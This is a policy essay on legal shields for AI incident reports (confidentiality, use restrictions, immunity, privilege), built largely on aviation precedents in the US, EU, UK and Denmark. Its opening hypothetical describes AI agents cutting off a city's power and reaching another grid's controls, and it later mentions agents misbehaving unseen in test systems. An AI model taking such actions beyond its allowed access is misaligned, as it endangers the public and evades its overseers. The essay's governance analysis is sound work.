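# Whether mandatory and voluntary AI incident reports need different legal protections

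## The two arguments and the kinds of legal protection

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, that the person or company involved sends to an outside body. Airlines, hospitals, railroads and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades. AI companies started later. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

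A report is mandatory if a law or binding rule requires it, with some penalty for not filing, and voluntary if no law requires it. Many regimes have a two-tier design, requiring reports of serious incidents and inviting reports of lesser ones. One proposal for a US federal database of AI incidents, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting would be voluntary for near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

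Suppose such a law is in force, and in March a company's AI agent cuts off power to part of a city. In May another of its agents reaches the controls of a second power network, but an engineer stops it in time. The law requires the company to report the March event and lets it choose whether to report the May one. A frank report of either would set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details are valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A shield is a legal protection for the report or for whoever files it. Should the law shield both reports, one of them, or neither?

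### Protection as the price of a voluntary report

The inducement argument is that people need a reason to report near misses they could legally keep quiet about. Filing a report takes time and creates a document that others may use against the person who wrote it. A government that wants the information therefore has to offer something in return, and the easiest thing to offer is protection from the consequences of reporting. Jon Beatty, who then led an aviation safety organisation, warned in Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Endorses State Letter Arising From ICAO Task Force* (2014) that without adequate protection, open reporting systems "will dry up and go away". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and suggests liability protections or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses.

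The opposite argument applies to mandatory reports. The penalty for not filing already gives a reason to file, and legal protections have drawbacks, so a legislature that adds one accepts those drawbacks to get reports it could simply require. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives this as the justification for countries that protect voluntary reports more strongly than mandatory ones.

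This assumes that the penalty is a real threat, but a regulator can punish a failure to file only if it learns of the incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. When a federal program required US states to collect data on dangerous roads, states refused to comply for fear of liability, according to a study from the National Academies Press. AI incidents probably vary in how easily a regulator can learn of them. A company that someone else's AI agent has broken into can report the break-in itself. But when an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own test systems, there may be no outside witness, so a duty to report depends heavily on the developer's willingness to obey it.

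### Why a duty to file may not be enough

According to the candor argument, a legal duty may get companies to file reports but will not make those reports candid, meaning complete and frank. A statute can require a date, a description and the name of the model. It is much harder to require the engineers' honest opinion of why a safeguard failed, or an admission that somebody had worried about it beforehand, because the regulator cannot easily tell when these are missing. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit has a strong reason to answer only the questions on the form.

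A US appeals court drew much the same contrast in a 1992 decision on public records requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) summarizes the government's interest as the "continued availability" of business information that is volunteered and the "continued reliability" of information that is compelled. ICAO similarly explains that some countries protect both kinds of report equally because reporters may then supply details they would otherwise leave out. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003, published in full by FindLaw), a case about the road data program. It held that Congress could reasonably believe that protecting the data would bring "more candid discussions of hazardous locations". This is a modest endorsement, because the Court had to decide only whether the belief was reasonable, not whether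 it was true.

Fear of litigation can also cause information to be lost before anyone writes a report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they expect it to turn up in court, and a reporting duty cannot recover an analysis that nobody wrote down.

Direct evidence on candor is scarce, partly because nobody can compare a report with the one its author would have written under a different law. The closest figure comes from a survey of healthcare providers, also in Wei and Heim, in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery in lawsuits. But this figure measures stated intentions, and because it concerns whether physicians would file at all, it supports the inducement argument more directly than the candor argument.

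A regulator has other ways to get detail from a reluctant company, such as asking precise questions, requiring the company to preserve its logs and sending its own investigators. US carmakers gave their regulator misleading and confusing answers when the rules were unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. Clearer rules might have prevented some of this without any shield. Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), recommends both preservation rules with independent investigations and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, a common name for shields, to encourage early and candid reports.

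Companies may also overestimate the legal danger of reporting. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* includes a warning from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute that mandatory reports could expose companies to litigation, and the reply that taking part in safety monitoring helps a company show reasonable care. The reply is fair for a careful company, but it offers much less to a careless one, even though others might learn more from the careless company's frank report.

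The fairness argument holds that the state should not force someone to supply the evidence against them. It does not depend on predicting what reporters will do. The best-known related principle is the right against self-incrimination, which in US law protects individuals but not corporations. In *Guillen*, the Court said Congress wished to make clear that the road data program was not an "effort-free tool in litigation" against state and local governments.

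The fairness argument favors protecting mandatory reports over voluntary ones, the reverse of the inducement argument. Someone who volunteers a report chose to create the evidence and has little to complain of, whereas a company under a legal duty had no choice. Still, a business that profits from a hazardous product and accepts reporting duties as a condition of selling it has a weaker complaint than a person facing punishment. The argument also supports protecting only the required report, not facts that a plaintiff could have found anyway. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the Court found no intent in the statute to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the program had never existed.

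International aviation law leaves the choice between these positions open. Under the rules in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which became applicable on 26 November 2026, countries "shall" protect voluntary reports and "should" extend the protection to mandatory ones.

### Four kinds of shield

Proposals for AI reporting often ask for a safe harbor without saying exactly which uses of a report it would prevent. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, for instance, suggests protecting companies from "legal liability arising from participation" in a reporting scheme. That phrase might mean several things, and a reporter who is protected from one use of a report can remain exposed to others.

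Confidentiality bars the recipient from disclosing the report or the reporter's identity, including under public records laws. For example, under the US Code's provisions on sharing cyber threat data, as published by GovInfo, data that a company shares with a state government is exempt from that state's open records law. Confidentiality does not stop a regulator that receives a report from opening a case, or a plaintiff from asking a court to make the company produce its own copy. The reporter's identity is also difficult to hide in an industry with only a few large companies, since a description of the incident may reveal it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, suggests that standard reports should avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. That would protect the reporter but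 remove the detail that a candid report is supposed to contain.

The same cyber provisions bar state governments from using the shared data to regulate a company's lawful activity. This is a use restriction, which means that no one may use the report itself against the reporter, but an accuser may prove the same facts with other evidence. The reporter can still be punished for the conduct, and an official who has read the report knows where to look for that evidence.

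A use restriction protects a reporter more when there is no other proof of the event. ICAO describes an air traffic controller who briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and the only proof of the event was the controller's own report, so a ban on using that report for punishment would amount to complete immunity. The employer could still deal with the danger. In ICAO's account, the controller might leave active duty for a medical review, without financial or reputational disadvantage. ICAO thinks it highly unlikely that others would have made similar reports if the employer had simply dismissed the controller.

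Enforcement immunity is a regulator's promise not to penalise the reporter for the conduct reported, or to waive the penalty, even if other evidence proves it happened. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots avoid penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. The promise binds only the regulator that makes it, so victims can still sue, and a prosecutor or another agency may still act.

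An evidentiary privilege keeps a document out of court evidence and discovery, the stage at which litigants must hand over documents. The highway statute in *Guillen* does this for road-hazard data in lawsuits over accidents at the places the data covers. A plaintiff can still get an accident report from the police who wrote it for their own purposes, even though the copy in the road agency's file is protected. This kind of privilege also doesn't prevent a fine or bad publicity.

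The exact wording of a legal protection can matter more than its label. The US cyber incident law CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protections as mandatory ones (PolicyRisk, 2026). The law includes a bar on lawsuits, but in the text on GovInfo the bar covers only litigation "solely based on" the submission of a report, so it does not block a suit over the incident itself.

### Individual reporters and firms

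A pilot and an airline can report the same flight and fear different things. *Safe for Whom?*, an August 2026 CircleID essay on AI incident reporting, was written by a pilot who once clipped the corner of controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, and who reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot in that position may worry about losing a licence, while a nurse who reports a wrong dose may worry about losing a job. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification, and of the reprisals or loss of reputation that could follow, is a primary reason why individuals do not report, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. Immunity from the regulator would reassure the pilot, but it would not protect the nurse from punishment by the hospital. This is why ICAO wants protection to cover action by employers as well as by the state.

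Firms worry more about lawsuits and competitors, so an evidentiary privilege may be worth more to them than a promise to conceal a name. They can also pay lawyers to word a report so that it reveals little.

Employees' fears, as well as the company's own, can affect what it reports, because a company can report only what its employees tell it. Wei and Heim note that individuals' fears also affect internal reporting when a government mandate requires an organisation to pass on reports that are not anonymous. A law that protects an AI company but not its engineers could therefore still result in incomplete reports.

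This also limits what AI regulators can borrow from other industries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation, where reporting duties coexist with non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of AI systems to report serious incidents. The aviation example shows that a legal duty and lenient treatment can coexist, but it doesn't show whether companies respond to leniency as pilots do.

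### What shields cost

An evidentiary privilege harms victims most directly. A person whom an AI system has harmed may have no other way to learn what its developer knew, and the franker the report, the more they lose by not seeing it. The Supreme Court said in *Guillen* that privileges "impede the search for the truth", and for that reason courts read them narrowly. ICAO proposes a compromise for lawsuits against airlines and other aviation companies. The court would presume that protected information stays out, but the plaintiff could overcome that presumption by showing precisely what they need, why it is relevant and that no other source has it. This would give victims more access than a flat ban, but people may be less candid in their reports because they cannot be sure who will eventually read them.

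Confidentiality keeps information from the public, including customers choosing a product and researchers looking for patterns across companies. The recipient of the reports can partly make up for this by publishing lessons with the names removed, though customers still couldn't use those lessons to identify which company to avoid. CircleID's essay argues that an AI reporting system will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons.

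Regulators who grant immunity give up a means of enforcement. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Accountability can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers' identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under laws that make companies report cybersecurity incidents to a state's attorney general. One possible reason is that the laws deterred unsafe practices. If so, immunity for those reports would have reduced the benefit.

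Even people who campaign for legal shields accept that the shields need limits. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the aviation lawyer Kenneth Quinn as saying, "We're not going to have immunity nor should we." He added that the administration of justice can itself benefit safety when an investigation reveals wilful misconduct or gross negligence. On that view, an AI company that knowingly ignored its engineers' warnings would be a poor candidate for immunity, even if it later gave a frank account of what it had done.

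## United States aviation: protection for voluntary reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed to pass the details to pilots at other airlines.

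The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US pilots and penalises them for breaking its rules, started a voluntary reporting program on 30 April 1975. In its first circular on the program, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency said that many people were probably staying silent because they feared punishment, and that the reports it did receive did not always contain meaningful information. The FAA therefore had both the inducement argument and the candor argument in mind from the beginning.

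The FAA first offered to waive discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it within five days. The waiver covered everyone because people might stay silent to protect a colleague as well as themselves. It excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

But these reports went to the FAA itself. The agency had learned from an earlier program on near midair collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could keep their names secret. The 1975 form still had a space for the reporter's name, with a box to tick for anonymity as far as the law allowed. Pilots who used the form had to trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which does aviation research but has no enforcement power over pilots, would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA's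 Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes an account from a private pilot who was flying alone up the California coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times without an answer, descended to stay below the controlled airspace around Monterey, then turned to follow the shoreline and strayed half a mile into the core of that airspace. The mistake lasted about a minute. The aircraft was broadcasting its position, so the FAA might have been able to identify it without the pilot's help.

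A pilot in this situation fills in a NASA form, almost always online, with an identification strip for their name and contact details. NASA first screens the report for crimes and accidents. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. These referrals still include the reporter's name, so someone who reports an accident through ASRS by mistake loses their anonymity.

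If the report describes neither, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then time-stamps the strip, which shows who filed the report, and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete anything in the report that might identify the reporter or other people involved. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

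After removing names, NASA sends reports of urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. Under a fifth of all reports enter the ASRS database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The Monterey account kept much useful detail. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace and choosing a poor route, and suggested putting a radio transceiver on a ridge south of Carmel. A story like this is easier to publish when many people could have written it. In June 2026 alone, NASA received 1,896 reports from general aviation pilots, a group that includes private pilots.

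### What the FAA promises

The FAA gives reporters two separate protections. The first, in 14 CFR 91.25, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the agency from using a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. The rule also covers information "derived" from a report, so an official could not use the report as a lead to build a case. But the FAA can still act if it learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller.

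The other protection applies in exactly that situation. The FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found, in an earlier enforcement action, that the person broke aviation law in the five years before the event.
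- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the last condition was met. The ten days used to run from the date of the flight. *Time to file a NASA report*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes how a later version of the circular relaxed this rule, which helps people who discover a mistake only afterwards.

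If the Monterey pilot met these conditions and the FAA opened a case from tracking data, the agency could still formally find that the pilot had broken the rules, but it would waive the penalty. That finding would count against the pilot under the five-year condition, so a second mistake two years later could bring a fine or suspension even if the pilot reported it on time. The pilot could still file more reports in the meantime, and the use restriction would apply to them.

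The use restriction is a binding regulation, but the waiver is a policy in a circular that states that it does not have the force of law. Neither protects the pilot from an employer or a lawsuit.

The current waiver is also narrower than the 1975 version. It protects only the person who files the report, and only if the violation was inadvertent. The 1975 version excluded only the worst kinds of conduct.

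ASRS is for individuals. Companies such as airlines and repair stations can use a separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which the law firm Shackelford notes waives the enforcement action itself, not just the penalty. Companies have to do more in return. Under a 2012 law, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, FAA inspectors must verify that an airline is fixing the underlying causes of a violation it discloses, and that neither they nor the airline had already identified a violation with the same root causes. Congress also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine whether the FAA was preventing abuse of the program. Proposals for an ASRS for AI developers often borrow terms that the FAA wrote for individual pilots, although the company program is the closer match.

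### Accidents and serious incidents

ASRS does not replace any report that the law requires. The main mandatory rules are in Part 830 of Title 49, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR). An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, defined as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The same applies to certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires, flight control failures and illness that leaves a required crew member unable to work.

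Some of these incidents are near misses. For example, an operator must notify the NTSB if a pilot flying on an instrument flight plan has to follow a collision-avoidance warning to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. US aviation therefore requires notice of the most dangerous near misses, while reporting less dangerous ones is voluntary.

After an accident, the operator has ten days to file a written report, and each crew member must attach a statement of the facts as they saw them. For an incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the recorders and any internal documents about the event.

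Part 830 offers no confidentiality or immunity. NTSB states in *Supporting Statement A*, its justification for the accident form, that it gives no assurance of confidentiality and typically puts the completed form in a public file, with the pilot's address and date of birth blacked out. The pilot or operator consents to the form's release by signing it.

When the NTSB asked for comments in 2021, an anonymous commenter objected to this policy, arguing that pilots who knew the form would become public might fill it out to avoid personal liability rather than to prevent the next accident. The NTSB replied that it had always released the forms and was only making its warning more visible. It did not address whether publicity made the answers less candid.

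The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the NTSB's own accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This protects the investigators' conclusions but not the form that the operator filled in.

The NTSB may be able to accept guarded answers on its report form because it has so much other evidence. Its investigators can examine the wreckage, listen to the recorders and interview the crew. Respondents can complete much of the form by ticking boxes or giving short answers, and the agency values the form partly because it saves investigators from collecting basic facts piecemeal. An AI regulator with weaker powers of investigation would depend more on the company's own account.

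The mandatory and voluntary systems can also apply to the same event, and a voluntary report can then protect a pilot from some consequences of the mandatory one. Suppose two aircraft nearly collide because a pilot misheard an instruction, and the operator has to notify the NTSB. The notice is not protected, and the FAA, which takes part in NTSB investigations, may learn of the mistake from it. But the pilot can avoid a penalty by also reporting the event to NASA within ten days, if the other conditions hold. If the aircraft had collided, the penalty would not be waived, because the event would be an accident.

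### When the law already requires the information

Airlines and manufacturers also send the FAA large amounts of safety data outside ASRS. Two statutes limit what the agency may disclose to the public, and they treat required information differently.

The older statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, dates from 1996 and covers only information that someone provides voluntarily, not information that a company must provide. It protects voluntary information only if the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering that type of information, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security responsibilities. This follows the inducement argument almost exactly, because secrecy depends on whether disclosure would discourage voluntary reporting.

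Congress added 49 U.S.C. 44735 in 2012. It requires no such finding, but it covers only the kinds of material listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. These include employee reports from the Aviation Safety Action Program, data that airlines collect from routine flights, and material from safety management systems, which are companies' formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. The original section protected this material only if the company submitted it voluntarily and no other law required the submission. The FAA may still release information after removing the identities of the people and companies involved.

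Two amendments have since extended the section to some required information. The first was in the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which required the FAA to make large manufacturers set up confidential systems for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal, and send the agency a summary of those reports at least twice a year. The summaries are mandatory, but the act bars the FAA from disclosing them to the public. Employees might report less to their employer if the summaries were published.

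The second amendment, in 2024, is broader. It protects material submitted "for any purpose relating to" a safety management system, including a system that regulations require. In 2021, FAA's *Safety Management System Data* had proposed protecting such material only when companies volunteered it. AAAE's *FAA Proposes to Designate SMS Data as 'Protected Information'*, an alert from an association of airport executives, reported that the FAA planned to keep the volunteered material separate from anything a company had to submit.

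The 2024 wording does not require the submission to be voluntary, and the more natural reading is that Congress meant to cover required submissions too. The wording could also be read to cover only voluntary submissions from a mandatory system, but the section already protected those, so the amendment would then add very little.

The 2020 act also broadened what counted as "voluntary." It created an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety practices, with the power to inspect their records. If a record already qualified for protection under either statute, the act "deemed" it voluntarily submitted when the company shared it with the panel, even though the panel could have demanded it.

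US law therefore protects more than voluntary reports. It now keeps some of the data that companies must submit about their safety systems confidential, but mandatory reports of particular accidents remain public. European aviation law also protects mandatory reports of individual events.

Even where these two statutes apply, they provide only confidentiality, not immunity or a privilege. AAAE also warned that the FAA's 2021 proposal did not appear to protect data from state and local open records laws, which someone might use to request the same records from a publicly owned airport.

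### What the number of reports can show

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA received 8,846 in February 2026 and 11,992 in June. Airline and air taxi pilots filed almost half of the June reports, and flight attendants filed another 2,022.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue collecting reports, gives an upper range of 126,000 ASRS reports a year. The NTSB expects about 1,400 accident and incident forms a year, so at NASA's upper figure there are roughly 90 voluntary reports for every mandatory form. This ratio is poor evidence for the effect of legal protection, because small mistakes are far more common than accidents and would produce more reports under almost any rules.

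The total also overstates how many reports ASRS attracts by itself. NASA expected 107,100 of those 126,000 reports, or 85%, to come from airlines forwarding reports their employees had already filed internally. Those employees may have been responding to their airline's own program and its protections. NASA expected about 18,900 people a year to report to it directly, which is a better measure.

There is some evidence that the waiver encourages pilots to report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to qualify for it. But this incentive also makes the reports unrepresentative, because pilots who suspect that the FAA noticed a mistake have the most to gain from filing, and those who broke a rule deliberately don't qualify for the waiver. A rise in reports of one type of violation might mean that it has become more common, or only that pilots are more worried about getting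 caught.

Some people clearly have other motives for reporting. A controller who saw a small aircraft cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, near New York, wrote that they were "absolutely begging" someone to review the approach, and that controllers had complained about it for years. The ASRS waiver does not apply to controllers who are covered by their own reporting program, yet controllers sent NASA 432 reports in June 2026. They may have had protection elsewhere, but this controller seemed mainly to want the danger fixed. The years of complaints also suggest that frank reports achieve little if nobody acts on them.

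To measure how much the legal protections matter, researchers would need to compare people who had them with similar people who did not. ASRS offers no obvious comparison group, because its terms apply across the country. The move from the FAA to NASA might have provided a rough test of confidentiality, but the FAA's circulars give no report counts from before and after it. NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data" if the government removes the protections. The prediction is plausible, and NASA knows its reporters well, but it made the prediction while seeking permission to continue the program and did not estimate the size of the loss.

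A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Reports to a charter and business aviation program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) declined during 2025. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, safer flying or better training as possible causes, but warned that employees might have stopped taking part (AIN, 2025). The last explanation looked more likely because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. ACSF (2026) later concluded that it could use its data to identify where risk was concentrated, but not yet to measure how much the risk had changed.

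This matters more for measuring hazards than for finding them. A single report about the approach to Dulles could have warned TWA's pilots in 1974, whether or not it was typical. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from the reports it receives, and it says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for crews during critical phases of flight. These results are a good reason to have a protected voluntary channel, but they do not show how many of the reports people would have submitted with weaker protection.

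The numbers are even less useful for judging candor. ACSF believes that crews disclose more, including their own errors, because their reports do not lead to enforcement. The Monterey pilot's account fits that view, but NASA does not verify reports, and it chooses which ones to publish. Comparing NASA's reports with the NTSB's public forms would not settle the question either, since those forms mostly describe accidents, which ASRS excludes. The best comparison would be between NTSB forms and NASA reports on the same serious incidents, but outside researchers would struggle to match them because NASA removes details that identify the people involved.

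## European aviation: protection for mandatory reports as well

US rules give pilots most of their legal protection for voluntary reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which replaced a 2003 directive, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report a wide range of hazards. It protects them in the same way whether or not they had a duty to report.

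### Who must report, and how fast

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to land while a maintenance vehicle is still on the runway, and the pilot sees the vehicle in time and climbs away. Under Article 4 of the regulation, the controller and the pilot each have 72 hours to report what happened, normally to their own employer. The employer has 72 hours from learning of the event to tell the national aviation authority, or the EU's aviation safety agency if that agency certified the employer. If the employer analyses the event and finds a safety risk, it must send its preliminary results and any planned fixes within 30 days of the first report. Its final results should normally follow within three months.

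The duty to report applies to pilots in command, air traffic controllers, people who manage airport safety, and people who build, maintain, refuel or load aircraft. They must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety and that fall into listed categories, such as near collisions, fuel problems, structural defects and crew members becoming unable to work. The duty covers far more events than US operators must report to the NTSB.

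Article 5 requires every aviation company and member state to run a voluntary reporting scheme for events outside the mandatory categories and for people who have no duty to report. A flight attendant could use it to warn that crews often rush a safety check. Individuals can choose whether to report, but a company that receives a report pointing to a possible safety risk must pass the details on to the authority. The regulation also lets authorities handle mandatory and voluntary reports in a single system, which would be harder to run if the two kinds had different protections.

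### Protection for individuals

The controller in the runway example would get several protections, and all of them apply equally to voluntary reports. The first is confidentiality. The staff who handle the report must protect the controller's identity, and the national database may not contain anyone's name or address. Other people at the company may see personal details only when an investigation absolutely requires it.

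The controller also gets a form of enforcement immunity. National authorities must not bring proceedings over an "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breach of the law if they know about it only because someone reported it under the regulation. The pilot's report would also reveal the controller's mistake, but the controller would keep the immunity because that report is made under the regulation too. If a passenger sent the authority a video of the event, the immunity would no longer apply. The US waiver for pilots who report to NASA is more generous on this point.

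A use restriction would still help the controller in the video case. If the authority started disciplinary or administrative proceedings, it could not use the information in the report against the reporter or anyone else the report mentions. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report either, a protection American pilots do not get from ASRS.

The authority can still act to keep people safe, for example by stopping the controller from working until they have had more training. The controller may well experience this as a punishment, even if nobody intends it as one.

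According to the regulation's preamble, people who already have a duty to report need protection because fear of self-incrimination and prosecution may discourage them from reporting. This argument is more about whether people report than about how candid they are. EU lawmakers evidently did not expect a duty alone to bring in every report.

According to the preamble, people who intentionally fail to file a mandatory report should lose their protection and face penalties, even if a colleague has reported the same event.

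### Just culture and its exceptions

The regulation calls this approach "just culture". Front-line workers and others should not face punishment for what they did or decided if it was in keeping with their experience and training, but the approach does not excuse gross negligence, deliberate rule-breaking or destructive acts. Because the standard depends partly on the person's experience and training, a trainee and a controller with twenty years of experience could deserve different treatment for the same mistake.

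Two exceptions remove the immunity, the use restriction and the protection from employers. One is wilful misconduct. The other applies only when a person shows a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure to take the care their job evidently requires, and their conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A controller who forgot about the vehicle on the runway would almost certainly keep their protection, but one who had switched off a runway alarm because it was annoying might lose it.

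In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, the psychologist James Reason contrasted just culture with the "no-blame" approach popular in the 1990s. He thought no-blame systems failed to confront people who repeatedly and wilfully did dangerous things. He also reported that organisations using just culture had judged only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. If that figure is typical, most people who report an error have little to fear. But people have to decide whether to report before anyone has judged their conduct, and the outcome will seem most uncertain to those with the most to hide.

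Companies must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on how they will apply these principles. These rules give employees some idea of what conduct their employer will punish, but do not bind prosecutors.

### What the airline gets

The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so an airline does not count as a reporter even though it must send reports of its own. Authorities must remove personal details from their databases, but they can keep the company's name.

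Airlines benefit from Article 15, which bars authorities from using reported information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. Outsiders also have limited access to the reports. An airline that asks for data about operations unlike its own will normally get only totals or anonymised information, and the public gets an anonymised annual safety review.

However, the authority can check how the airline responds to a hazard and make it do more if the response is inadequate. The preamble calls for penalties for companies that do not analyse the reports they collect or do not act on the problems they find. It also leaves civil claims to national law, so an injured passenger can still sue.

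It is less clear whether the enforcement immunity covers companies. Article 16 does not specify whose inadvertent breaches authorities must overlook, so an airline might argue that its own are included. The preamble makes this argument harder to defend because it justifies the rule entirely by individuals' fears. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it relied on aviation as a precedent to seek immunity for the reports it must file under the EU's AI Act.

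### The United Kingdom

The UK was protecting mandatory reports decades before the EU regulation. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has run a mandatory reporting scheme since 1976. The CAA describes the scheme in *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, guidance from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. The CAA's policy was not to bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that it learned of only through the scheme, except in cases of gross negligence. The EU regulation later used very similar wording.

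People especially worried about being identified could ask the CAA for extra confidentiality. The CAA would discuss the event with them, destroy the original report and keep a version without identifying details. It accepted that this might hamper an investigation, but said it would rather have a confidential report than no report.

The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit. The British version of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, has the same main protections and exceptions, with the CAA and the government taking over the roles of member states.

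British aviation workers can also report voluntarily to the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which is independent of the CAA. Like ASRS, CHIRP has no power over their licences. It supplements the mandatory scheme, which Paylor (2007) describes as the top layer of the British reporting system.

### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark offers the best-known evidence on what happens when a country protects reports it already requires. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who was head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, described Denmark's experience in a paper for Hayhurst and Holloway's *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (2003).

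Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers already had to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. They reported about 15 a year. Controllers had faced prosecution, fines and licence suspensions over such events, and the press covered safety lapses aggressively.

Reports were also open to the public. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law required the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

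In 2000 the chair of the controllers' association said on a prime-time national television news programme that controllers were not reporting separation losses, as the law required, because they feared punishment and disclosure. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and in May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a new law.

The law kept the duty to report, with a fine for anyone who failed to do so. It freed people from prosecution and discipline for events that they reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also exempted the reports from the freedom of information law and made it an offence to break their confidentiality. The authority had to publish anonymized statistics twice a year to keep the public informed.

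The immunity covered only people who filed their own reports. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was immune only if he or she had also reported it. Each therefore had a reason to file without waiting for the other.

The new system opened on 15 August 2001. Naviair received 20 reports from controllers in the first 24 hours, more than it had been getting in a year, and 980 in the first twelve months. Nørbjerg thinks the fair comparison is between reports of separation losses, which were mandatory under both systems. These reports rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 a year two years later. He warns against the common comparison of the 980 with the previous year's 15, because the law also made controllers report many events that they had not had to report before.

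### How much the Danish numbers prove

Reports of separation losses roughly tripled, even though the duty to report them was not new. The increase more likely came from better reporting than from more aircraft getting too close to each other, since the controllers themselves admitted that they had been hiding such events.

The figures for pilots are weaker evidence. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark submitted to ICAO, states that reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%. It also describes the earlier system as "non-mandatory", which seems to contradict Nørbjerg. Both could be right if reporting had been voluntary for pilots but mandatory for controllers when separation was lost. In that case, pilots became obliged to report and gained protections at the same time, so nobody can tell which change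 caused the increase.

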